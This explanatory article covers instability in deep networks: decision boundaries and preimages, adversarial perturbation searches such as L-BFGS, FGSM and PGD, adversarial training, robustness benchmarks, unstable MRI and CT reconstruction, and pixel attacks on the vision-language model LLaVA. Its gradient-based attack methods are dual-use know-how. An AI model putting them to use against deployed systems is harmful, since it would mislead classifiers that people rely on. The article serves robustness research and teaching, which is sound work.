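# Instability of deep networks: why similar inputs get different outputs, and what analysing the input space adds to testing

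## Decision regions, boundaries and preimages

A deep neural network is a function built from many simple layers. Training adjusts the constants in these layers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers use such networks to label photographs, control vehicles and advise pilots. Many of these networks are unstable, meaning that a small change in the input that should not affect the answer can change the output a great deal. For example, two photographs that look identical to a person can receive different labels.

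Instability is most worrying where a network replaces handwritten logic that people could inspect. In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (NeurIPS 2020 workshop), Matoba and Fleuret studied a network that gives a pilot turning advice when another aircraft comes close. They noted that deep networks can "map similar inputs to very different outputs", which makes safety-critical use problematic. If two nearly identical encounters can produce different advice, then good advice in every tested encounter doesn't guarantee good advice in the encounters between them. Matoba and Fleuret therefore computed the complete set of inputs that leads to each piece of advice. Input-space analysis is the general name for such work, which describes sets of inputs and their outputs instead of checking inputs one at a time.

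### Scores, answers and regions

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its input is a vector x of n numbers. The aircraft network takes three numbers (two distances and an angle), while a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072. The network computes a score for each of the m classes, y₁(x), …, yₘ(x), and chooses the class with the largest score. Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which preserves their order and so does not change the chosen class.

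The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs to which the network gives that answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, define it by comparing scores, which amounts to

Ωᵢ = { x : yᵢ(x) > yⱼ(x) for every j ≠ i }.

A decision region can have separate parts. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) computes the region of one class for a small network with two inputs. Part of the region lies below the line x₂ = 1 and the rest lies above x₂ = 4. The network assigns every input in the strip between them to the other class.

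The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two answers tie for the highest score, so a tiny step can change the answer. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the boundary between classes i and j as the set where their scores are equal, yᵢ(x) = yⱼ(x). With more than two classes, the definition must also require that no other score is higher, since a tie between two losing scores doesn't affect the answer.

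Both notions fit inside a more general one. Given a function f and a set Y of outputs, the preimage of Y is the set of all inputs that f maps into Y:

f⁻¹(Y) = { x : f(x) ∈ Y }.

Many inputs can share one output, and the preimage contains all of them, so the notation f⁻¹(Y) does not require f to have an inverse. A decision region is the preimage of the set of score vectors in which one particular score is the largest. In practice inputs have limits (a pixel cannot be brighter than white), so *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a restricted preimage, the part of f⁻¹(Y) inside a stated box of inputs. One of its examples is a network that assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots. The restricted preimage of "lot 1" is the part of the square that the network labels as lot 1, whether or not it matches the painted lines.

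Judging whether two inputs are close requires a measure of length, and two are standard. For a change d = (d₁, …, dₙ), the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, √(d₁² + … + dₙ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, max |dᵢ|. The two can differ greatly in high dimension. For example, adding 0.01 to each of 3,072 pixel values is a change with ℓ∞ length 0.01 and ℓ2 length about 0.55. An input's distance to the boundary is the length of the smallest change that alters the network's answer, so a reported distance means little unless the norm is stated.

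### A network small enough to draw

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z). It passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A typical layer of a ReLU network forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies this function to each sum; each such unit is a neuron. The following network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

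Its answer is "accept" when s is at least 1 and "reject" otherwise. (To match the definition of a classifier, treat s as the score for "accept" and the constant 1 as the score for "reject", with ties going to "accept".)

Each neuron is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero. Once it is clear which neurons are on, no maximum remains in the formula and s is a plain linear expression. The list of which neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern, and two neurons allow four patterns:

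| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Where in the square | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right: x₁ > \|x₂\| | 2x₁ |
| on | off | top: x₂ > \|x₁\| | x₁ + x₂ |
| off | on | bottom: −x₂ > \|x₁\| | x₁ − x₂ |
| off | off | left: −x₁ > \|x₂\| | 0 |

The diagonals of the square separate the four pieces. Neighbouring formulas agree on the diagonal between them, so the score has no jumps. Larger ReLU networks have the same structure with far more pieces. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) gives b^(kn) as the order of growth in the number of pieces for a network of k layers with n neurons each, where b is the number of linear parts in the activation function (two for a ReLU).

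Setting s = 1 in each piece gives the boundary. It is the vertical line x₁ = 0.5 on the right, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 at the top, and its mirror image, x₁ − x₂ = 1, at the bottom. Together they form a bent line from (0, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) to (0, −1), and the network accepts every point on it or to its right.

The inputs (0.49, 0) and (0.51, 0) have scores of 0.98 and 1.02. The scores differ by only 0.04, but the answers are different. Even if a score varies gradually, choosing the largest score can turn a slight difference into a different answer. The answer is what matters to a pilot who sees only "turn left" or "turn right".

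The input (0.49, 0) lies 0.01 from the boundary in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. For (0, 0.8), the nearest part of the boundary lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The shortest way to reach it in either norm is to raise both coordinates by 0.1, a distance of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and about 0.14 in ℓ2.

### Why a boundary must exist

Every classifier that gives more than one answer has pairs of nearby inputs that get different outputs, so the pair (0.49, 0) and (0.51, 0) is not by itself a fault in the network.

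Suppose a classifier gives different answers at inputs a and b, and every point on the straight line between them is a possible input. The answer at the midpoint must differ from the answer at a or the answer at b, so at least one half of the line has different answers at its two ends. That half can be halved in the same way, and after k halvings the ends are ‖b − a‖/2ᵏ apart and still receive different answers. In the example, (0, 0) scores 0 and (1, 0) scores 2, and ten halvings of the line between them produce two inputs less than 0.001 apart that receive different answers.

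This argument does not depend on the network's design or training. If the scores are also continuous (free of jumps) and the domain is connected (in one piece), an exact tie must exist as well. With two classes, the difference between the scores is positive at one input and negative at another, so it must be zero somewhere. If the domain were instead two separate pieces, a classifier could give one answer on each piece and have no boundary. The usual domain for an image classifier is connected, because it is the full box of pixel values, including images that are only noise.

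Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that no classifier of real-valued inputs that gives more than one answer can be robust everywhere, however small the permitted change. The result also holds for inputs that move in steps, as long as the permitted change is at least one step. They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile", which seems too strong. In their own example, a one-input classifier fitted to five training points switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The training point 0.7 lies 0.0054 above the switch, so a proof that every input within 0.005 of 0.7 receives class 1 is correct, even though some other input sits exactly on the boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva are right, however, that proofs at chosen points do not justify a claim about all points.

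Other researchers accept the theorem and aim for a weaker guarantee. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra output meaning "no answer" and require a strip of abstention, at least as wide as the permitted change, between any two regions with different labels. The output still flips at the edges of the strip, but only between an answer and an abstention, which is an improvement wherever abstaining is safe. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) leaves the network unchanged and looks for the lowest confidence threshold above which no permitted change alters the answer. In the example network, a change of up to 0.05 in each input moves the score by at most 0.1, so any input whose score is more than 0.1 away from 1 keeps its answer.

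### Where the boundary ought to run

If some boundary is unavoidable, instability has to mean that a boundary crosses a part of the input space where the right answer does not change. Li and colleagues compare the network's answer f(x) with the true answer c(x), each of which has its own boundary. For an input x and a nearby input x′, they distinguish three requirements that are easy to confuse. Accuracy means that f(x′) = c(x′). Consistency means that f(x′) = f(x), whether or not those answers are correct. The third requirement, f(x′) = c(x), means that the network gives every input in the neighbourhood the correct answer for x.

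The example network shows how these differ. Suppose the right rule is "accept when x₁ is at least 0.5". Then the flip between (0.49, 0) and (0.51, 0) violates consistency, yet both answers are correct. Near the top of the square, the inputs (0.05, 0.94) and (0.05, 0.96) score 0.99 and 1.01, so the network rejects the first and accepts the second. This flip is instability, because the right rule rejects both. The step is the same size as in the first pair, and the score changes even less. A search for small changes that alter the output would find both pairs, but telling them apart requires knowing the right rule.

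The network also makes the opposite error of having no boundary where there should be one. It accepts both (0.45, 0.9) and (0.55, 0.9), but the true boundary runs between them and the first should be rejected. The two answers are consistent even though one is wrong, so a proof of consistency is evidence of correctness only in neighbourhoods that the true boundary does not cross.

Nobody can write down the true boundary for photographs, but there is indirect evidence that a well-placed one is possible. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports distances between images of different classes in four standard datasets. Apart from a handful of noisy examples, these images are about three to seven times as far apart as the largest change that robustness experiments usually permit. A boundary halfway between them would therefore be at least one and a half times that change away from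 each image. The collected images are rather clean, and a dog that looks like a cat may turn up outside these datasets. Still, the result is evidence against the view that the classes are too close together to separate with a margin. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) makes a related theoretical argument that deep learning produces unstable networks even though stable ones exist.

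The useful question about any particular network is then where its boundary lies, and how that compares with where it should.

### Four ways to question a network

Matoba and Fleuret sort the methods for answering such questions by what each takes in and returns. Here f is the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of outputs. The last column shows each method applied to the example network, with the network's score s as the output.

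| Task | Takes in | Returns | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | f, X and Y | Yes or no: do all inputs in X avoid Y? | X: inputs within 0.1 of (0.3, 0) in ℓ∞; Y: scores of at least 1. Yes |
| Reachability | f and X | f(X), every output that X can produce | Same X: all scores from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Inversion | f and one output y | f⁻¹({y}), every input with exactly that output | y = 1: the bent boundary line |
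| Preimage | f and Y | f⁻¹(Y), every input with an output in Y | Scores of at least 1: the whole "accept" region |

Verification is the most familiar of these. In local robustness verification, X is a small neighbourhood of one input and Y contains every answer except the expected one. The weakness of verification is that each run answers only one question. Matoba and Fleuret mention an earlier suite of 45 tests for aircraft networks, and checking an image classifier around every training image would take one run per image.

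The other tasks return sets, and we can use one set to settle many yes-or-no questions. We can compare f(X) with any forbidden set of outputs, and f⁻¹(Y) with any set of inputs, including sets chosen after the computation. We can also use a preimage to measure what share of inputs produce outputs in Y, which a single yes-or-no answer can't provide. In the example, the "accept" region has area 1.25 in a square of area 4, so the network accepts about 31 per cent of all inputs.

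Inversion is the special case of a preimage in which Y holds a single output. Matoba and Fleuret give *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* as their example. That paper describes a procedure for finding every input that produces a given set of activities in one layer of a ReLU network. Even one output can have a large preimage. In the example network, every input in the left-hand piece, which is a quarter of the square, gives the score 0.

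Matoba and Fleuret list their own paper, whose algorithm works backwards through the layers, under "preimage". Forets and Schilling trace the idea to an earlier algorithm by Maire for sets defined by linear inequalities. Networks at that time mostly used smooth activation functions, for which the algorithm could in general give only an approximate answer.

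## Evidence that similar inputs receive different outputs

### The first searches

The evidence that trained classifiers have boundaries in the wrong places goes back to 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, the problem is to

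minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1.

The change r is an adversarial perturbation, a small input change that someone has chosen by search in order to change the output. Finding the smallest one exactly is generally too hard for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a simpler expression:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is low when the network gives the altered image the label l, and the constant c sets the weight given to the size of the change r. If c is too large, the best r is too small to change the label, and if c is too small, r is larger than it needs to be. Szegedy and colleagues therefore varied c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. For each c, a standard optimisation routine (L-BFGS) adjusted all the pixels of r together, using the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The length of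 the resulting r is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, since a shorter r that changes the label may exist.

The search succeeded on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried, for several kinds of network. These included small classifiers for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. For AlexNet, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 photographs, which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. In their AlexNet illustration, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

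The MNIST networks needed larger changes. One with two hidden layers of 200 neurons misclassified 1.54 per cent of ordinary test digits, but perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as strong still left roughly half of the digits correctly classified.

The search also succeeded against classifiers with no hidden layers, so depth alone does not explain the instability. One of these classifiers needed an average change of 0.062, about the same as the deeper networks. Another, which a heavy penalty on large weights had made much flatter, needed 0.14, but it misclassified 20 per cent of ordinary test digits. Its greater stability came with a large loss of accuracy, a pattern that recurs in much newer networks.

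Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made for one network would fool others. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and perturbed test digits until each network got all of its own digits wrong. They then tested each network on the digits perturbed for the others. When the two networks had been trained on different halves, the error rate was between 5.1 and 8.2 per cent. With random noise of about the same size, it was 2.2 to 2.6 per cent, hardly more than the ordinary error rate. When they scaled the perturbations up to 0.1, the error rate across halves rose to between 22 and 50 per cent, while the rate with noise of that strength was still below 3 per cent.

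At the original perturbation size, a network trained on the other half of the data classified more than nine in ten of the perturbed digits correctly. But its error rate was at least twice the rate for random noise, so the weak spots can't be purely an accident of one training run or one set of examples. The networks were small by today's standards, so the experiment is best read as the discovery of the effect, and is weak evidence of how large the effect is in current systems.

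### Changes that nobody designed

Damaging changes found by an optimiser may not occur in ordinary use. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) reports cases that arose without an attacker. In one, two neighbouring video frames look the same to a person, but a leading classifier of the time gave "fox" a score of 27 per cent on the first and 63 per cent on the second. A program that reports a fox whenever the score is above 50 per cent would report one only in the second frame. This single chosen example shows that the effect occurs naturally, but not how often.

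In their larger test, Zheng and colleagues collected 650,000 pictures from Google Image Search and paired each with a near-duplicate, made by compressing the picture, shrinking it to a thumbnail or cropping it slightly. A network turned each picture into a list of 64 numbers, and pictures that look alike should get lists that are close together. The distance between the lists was at most 0.1 for 76 per cent of the pairs in which the copy was compressed with JPEG at quality 50. Some of the other pairs were about as far apart as pairs of plainly different pictures, so no distance threshold can sort all such cases correctly.

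The same compression also affected classification. The Inception network's first choice of label was right for 77.8 per cent of the original ImageNet validation images. This fell to 75.1 per cent at quality 50 and 61.1 per cent at quality 10. The fall at quality 50 is a net loss of 1,350 correct answers across the 50,000 images. More answers than that probably changed, since some images may have moved from a wrong label to the right one or from one wrong label to another. Quality 10 leaves visible blocks, so the larger fall is weaker evidence about images that look identical.

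Zheng and colleagues proposed a remedy, stability training, which adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L₀(x) + α·D(f(x), f(x′)).

L₀ is the usual loss on the original image x. The copy x′ is x with random noise added to each pixel, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and α sets the weight of this second term. The noisy copy affects only the second term, so the network is trained to give x and x′ similar outputs but not to solve the original task on noisy images. Zheng and colleagues tested a network that ranks images by similarity, scoring it by the number of correct orderings minus incorrect ones. Adding noisy copies to the training examples lowered its score from 7,312 to 6,300, whereas using the stability term gave a score of 7,368.

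Stability training partly improved classification, raising first-choice accuracy from 61.1 to 67.9 per cent at quality 10 and from 75.1 to 75.7 per cent at quality 50. In the near-duplicate test, it raised the share of pairs within a distance of 0.1 from 76 to 86 per cent.

Newer networks still perform worse on images with ordinary distortions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports results on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with distortions such as blur and noise at five levels of severity. Distortion affects all the models it compares, though the best handle mild distortion well. A large version of CLIP, a type of network that learns to match images with captions, has the lowest average failure score, but its score still rises from 6.4 at the mildest level to 39.3 at the harshest. The score of a network trained on ImageNet alone rises from 30.3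 to 81.7.

### Instability without a decision boundary

Medical imaging is a useful test of whether instability is just a side effect of sorting inputs into classes. Every classifier with more than one answer has a boundary somewhere, but no boundary has to exist when the output is a picture.

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or computed tomography (CT) scanner does not record a picture directly. It records measurements y = Ax, where x is the true image and the matrix A describes the scanner. To save time or radiation, the scanner often takes only a fraction of the full set of measurements, and software must then estimate x from y. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six neural networks that do this job. For each network f they searched for a perturbation r that makes

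‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ large while ‖r‖ stays small.

They also added small visible details to the images, such as letters and card symbols, to see whether the details survived. Finally, they varied the number of measurements; more measurements should produce a better picture. In the perturbation and detail tests, they ran an established method without a neural network on the same data, to tell a fault in the network from a difficulty in the problem itself.

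| Network | Scanner | Tiny perturbation | Small added detail | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | MRI | Severe false features | Kept | Better picture |
| AUTOMAP | MRI | Picture breaks up | Kept | Cannot vary |
| MRI-VN | MRI | Severe false features | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT | False features, less unstable | – | Worse picture |
| DAGAN | MRI | – | Badly blurred | Worse picture |
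| Ell 50 | CT | – | Lost | Worse picture, steepest decline |

Antun and colleagues tested Deep MRI with three perturbations of increasing size. The largest produced a reconstruction that a doctor would reject at once. The smallest was more dangerous because it was invisible in the image but led to false features in the reconstruction that could pass for real ones. In a test of AUTOMAP, they placed a small heart symbol in a brain scan, and it disappeared from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew. The established method still worked under the same perturbations.

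Losing a small detail is the opposite fault from instability, because the output fails to change when it should. A network can have one fault without the other. Deep MRI preserved the added symbols very well but was highly unstable under tiny perturbations, so a network's passing one of these tests is little reason to expect it to pass another.

Antun and colleagues showed these failures on selected images and accepted that large statistical tests might show that the false features are rare in practice. Gottschling and colleagues (2020), however, argue in *The troublesome kernel* that when such failures exist, they are not rare. Some of their examples involve only random noise in the measurements, with no search for a perturbation that causes failure.

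Their explanation starts from the kernel of A, the set of image changes that leave the measurements unchanged. No method can recover such a detail from the measurements alone. Details that the scanner barely records cause a related problem. Suppose two images differ by a detail of length 1, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. A network that reconstructs both images correctly must change its output by 1 when its input changes by 0.01, so it can also magnify noise in that direction a hundredfold. A more stable method would have to leave out some of the detail.

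Antun and colleagues call it paradoxical that deep learning is unstable on a problem with stable and accurate solutions. Gottschling and colleagues argue that a network can become unstable by being too accurate on its training images, and that ordinary training may encourage this, which complicates the comparison with the established method.

### Training against the worst perturbation

For classifiers, the main remedy is adversarial training. Ordinary training chooses weights θ that make the total loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training, in the form that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, give, instead chooses weights that make the loss small after the worst permitted change to each example:

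min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its correct label, δ is a perturbation and ε is the largest permitted length of δ. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with this formulation and with the usual test on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. In that test, ε is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so every colour value can move by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

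In practice, training alternates between the two parts of the formula. The inner part usually runs projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel outside the permitted range. After a few rounds, the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label.

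The example network with s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can illustrate one step of adversarial training. At the input (0.6, 0), the score is 1.2 and the right answer is "accept". If each coordinate may change by up to 0.05, the worst change lowers x₁ to 0.55 and the score to 1.1. Adversarial training then adjusts the weights to raise the score at (0.55, 0), which tends to push the boundary away from the original input. Stability training would instead use a random nearby point, which is usually a much easier case.

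The inner search makes adversarial training need much more computation. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 3 to 30 times as much as ordinary training. Faster versions search in a single step instead of several, but they can produce a network that withstands the one-step search and almost nothing else, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a one-step training method at a radius of 8/255 produced a network that classified 84.89 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.00 per cent under a strong attack. At a radius of 4/255, the same method had reached 61.58 per cent under attack. A user could not have detected the collapse at 8/255 from the ordinary test accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that an otherwise strong one-step method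 collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed.

### How much instability remains

Researchers usually report such a network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, because a weak search misses perturbations that a better one would find. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had a robust accuracy of 51.31 per cent under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and found that earlier evaluations had often overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit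 on robust accuracy, since failing to find a perturbation does not prove that none exists.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The first four rows below show the most robust model in each of his categories. The last row shows a network with about one billion parameters that Wang and colleagues trained on more than a billion images. Its clean accuracy comes from their published model list. The final column, calculated from the other two percentages, is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified under attack.

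| Test images | Norm and radius | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Bunzel | 95.51% | 87.28% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bunzel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Bunzel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | 15% |

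Even strong defences leave a lot of instability. About one in five images that the best CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly has a perturbation within 8/255 that changes the network's prediction, and a better attack could only raise that share. Perturbations this small are unlikely to change the true class, given the gaps between classes that *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured.

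These records are also fairly old. The newest model in Bunzel's 2026 survey dates from 2024, as does Wang and colleagues' network. More recent experiments with small networks and training that uses little compute give lower figures, as expected. The safeguarded one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reached 50.45 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

All these percentages depend heavily on the radius. For the best one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 76 per cent at 2/255 to 62 per cent at 4/255, 42 per cent at 8/255 and 26 per cent at 10/255. For a small network with multi-step training, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 47 per cent at 8/255, 22 per cent at 16/255 and 11 per cent at 32/255.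 Guessing among ten classes would give 10 per cent, so hardly any protection remains at the largest radius.

Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each model with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a closely related design, and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one, but the exact matches show a similar gap of 7.9 points.

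The two accuracies should be read together, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but useless. The larger network from Wang and colleagues has both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than the best ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey. This suggests that part of the accuracy lost in making networks robust comes from training networks that are too small on too little data, although the two models also differ in other ways.

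### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image with a question or instruction and replies in text. LLaVA, an openly available example, uses a CLIP network to turn the image into numbers that its language model can process. An attacker can therefore change the pixels slightly, keep the question the same, and check whether the reply changes.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with its original CLIP network "almost completely fails" under attack at a radius of 8/255. Its remedy is adversarial training that adjusts an existing image network instead of training a new one. Compared with FARE, an earlier method of the same type, this raised average accuracy on questions about images by only 1.4 per cent and the average caption score by 1.8 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption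 matches captions that people wrote.

The attack uses the same kind of search as in 2013, so attaching a language model to an image network evidently does not remove the problem. But LLaVA is much weaker than the leading commercial models, so we can't infer their failure rates from its own. An attack on pixels also does not measure whether a model would answer differently if the user reworded the question.

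### What counts as similar text

Rewording needs a notion of similarity other than a norm, because a language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. Counting the characters or words that differ can be badly misleading. The questions "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" and "Is this drug unsafe in pregnancy?" differ by two letters and have opposite answers, while a question can be completely reworded and keep exactly the same meaning.

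A second option is to convert both texts into lists of numbers with another network and measure the distance between the lists. This gives a convenient score, but the score depends on that network, which may also place similar texts far apart, as the image network did with some of the near-duplicate pictures.

When testing for instability, two prompts count as similar if they ask for the same thing and so have the same right answer, however many edits separate them. Adding a blank line or writing "A." instead of "(A)" before a multiple-choice option almost never changes the right answer. Reordering the options is also acceptable, as long as the comparison uses the content of the chosen option and not its letter. With a paraphrase, someone has to check that the new wording has not added a hint, removed a condition or made the question ambiguous, because a different answer might then be right.

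A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Many systems choose each token partly at random, and even when they don't, rounding differences between runs on parallel hardware can occasionally change a token. This variation can easily be mistaken for an effect of rewording, but it is not instability, because the input has not changed.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to each of two wordings of a yes-or-no question with probability 0.7. One run on each wording will produce different answers 42 per cent of the time. Two runs on the same wording will also differ 42 per cent of the time, so the rewording has had no effect.

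Now let p be 0.9 and q be 0.6, so that the wording does matter. One run on each wording gives different answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is again 0.42. Two runs on the same wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p) = 0.18 for the first wording and 2q(1 − q) = 0.48 for the second, an average of 0.33. Rewording has therefore added 0.09 to the rate of disagreement. In general it adds (p − q)², which is small even when the probabilities shift considerably. Counting changed answers from single runs is therefore a poor way to measure sensitivity to wording. A better test runs each wording many times and compares the two rates of "yes".

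## How a small input change moves the output

### Many small changes add up

The simplest classifier computes one weighted sum of its inputs, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and answers according to whether the sum is positive or negative. A change η to the input moves this score by w·η. If no input may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each input then adds ε|wᵢ|, so the score rises by

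ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is the ℓ1 norm of w.

Suppose an image has 3,072 colour values, each has a weight of size 0.01, and each may change by 8/255. Changing one value can move the score by about 0.0003, but changing all of them can move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the values changed in random directions, most contributions would cancel and a typical shift would be about 0.017.

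Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this accumulation as the main cause of instability. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the shift is εmn, so it can grow with the number of inputs while the change to each one, ε, stays too small to see. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes an older idea that adversarial inputs are like the rational numbers among the reals, close to every point but almost never encountered. Later work found that adversarial inputs fill whole regions. This is expected with a linear score, because every input beyond the boundary gets the other answer.

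A change must cancel the whole score to reach the boundary, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖₁. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an explicit step of twice this length, which turns the score w·x into −w·x. In the example, ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, so an image with a score of 0.3 is about 0.0098 from the boundary, or about 2.5 of the 255 colour steps.

Having many inputs does not by itself bring the boundary close. If we repeat each pixel of an image four times and give every copy the original weight, the score and ‖w‖₁ both quadruple, so the distance stays the same. The distance is small only when the positive and negative contributions to w·x nearly cancel on ordinary images. This cancellation explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why training would produce weights that cancel.

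### The gradient as a local set of weights

For a deep network, let g(x) be the score of the chosen class minus the score of a rival class. This is the margin, and the answer changes when it reaches zero. Close to x, the margin behaves like a weighted sum:

g(x + η) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·η.

The gradient ∇g(x), which lists the slope of the margin with respect to each input, replaces w. The estimated distance to the boundary is the margin divided by a norm of the gradient: g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖₁ for ℓ∞ distance and g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖₂ for ℓ2 distance. With several rival classes, the estimate is the smallest value across them.

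In the two-neuron network from earlier, the score near (0, 0.8) is x₁ + x₂ and the threshold is 1, so the margin there is 0.2 and the gradient is (1, 1). The estimated distances to the boundary are 0.2/2 = 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14 in ℓ2. Both equal the true distances because the straight path to the boundary stays in one linear piece. Elsewhere the estimate can be too small or too large. At (0.8, 0.75) it gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.30, but the true distance is 0.39. At (−0.5, 0) both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so the estimate is infinite, although the boundary is 0.75 away in ℓ∞.

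The gradient also gives the harmful direction. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the slope of the loss J with respect to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single full-size step, η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This is the worst permitted change for a two-class linear classifier, but for a deep network it is close to the worst only if the slopes stay roughly constant over the step. Projected gradient descent, the usual attack in adversarial training, follows the slopes in several small steps instead.

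With ε = 0.25 on MNIST digits, this single step gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9 per cent and a deeper network one of 89.4 per cent. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude step as evidence that deep networks are "too linear". The result does show that the slope at an input helps predict the output some distance away. But a nearly linear network with gentle slopes could still have a decision boundary far from the input, and they point out that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can represent a function that stays constant around each training example. When they trained a larger version of the deeper network partly on the altered digits, its error rate under the same attack fell to 17.9 per cent.

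### A guaranteed limit on amplification

The gradient at one input guarantees nothing about the inputs around it. A guarantee needs a number K such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ K‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs.

The smallest such K is the network's Lipschitz constant. It is hard to compute for a large network, but an upper bound is easy. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, and a layer with weight matrix W stretches a difference by at most the matrix's spectral norm, ‖W‖. Multiplying the limits for all L layers gives

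K ≤ ‖W_L‖ × … × ‖W₁‖.

Both layers of the two-neuron network have norm √2. The product of these norms is 2, which equals the slope of the score in the right-hand piece, where s = 2x₁.

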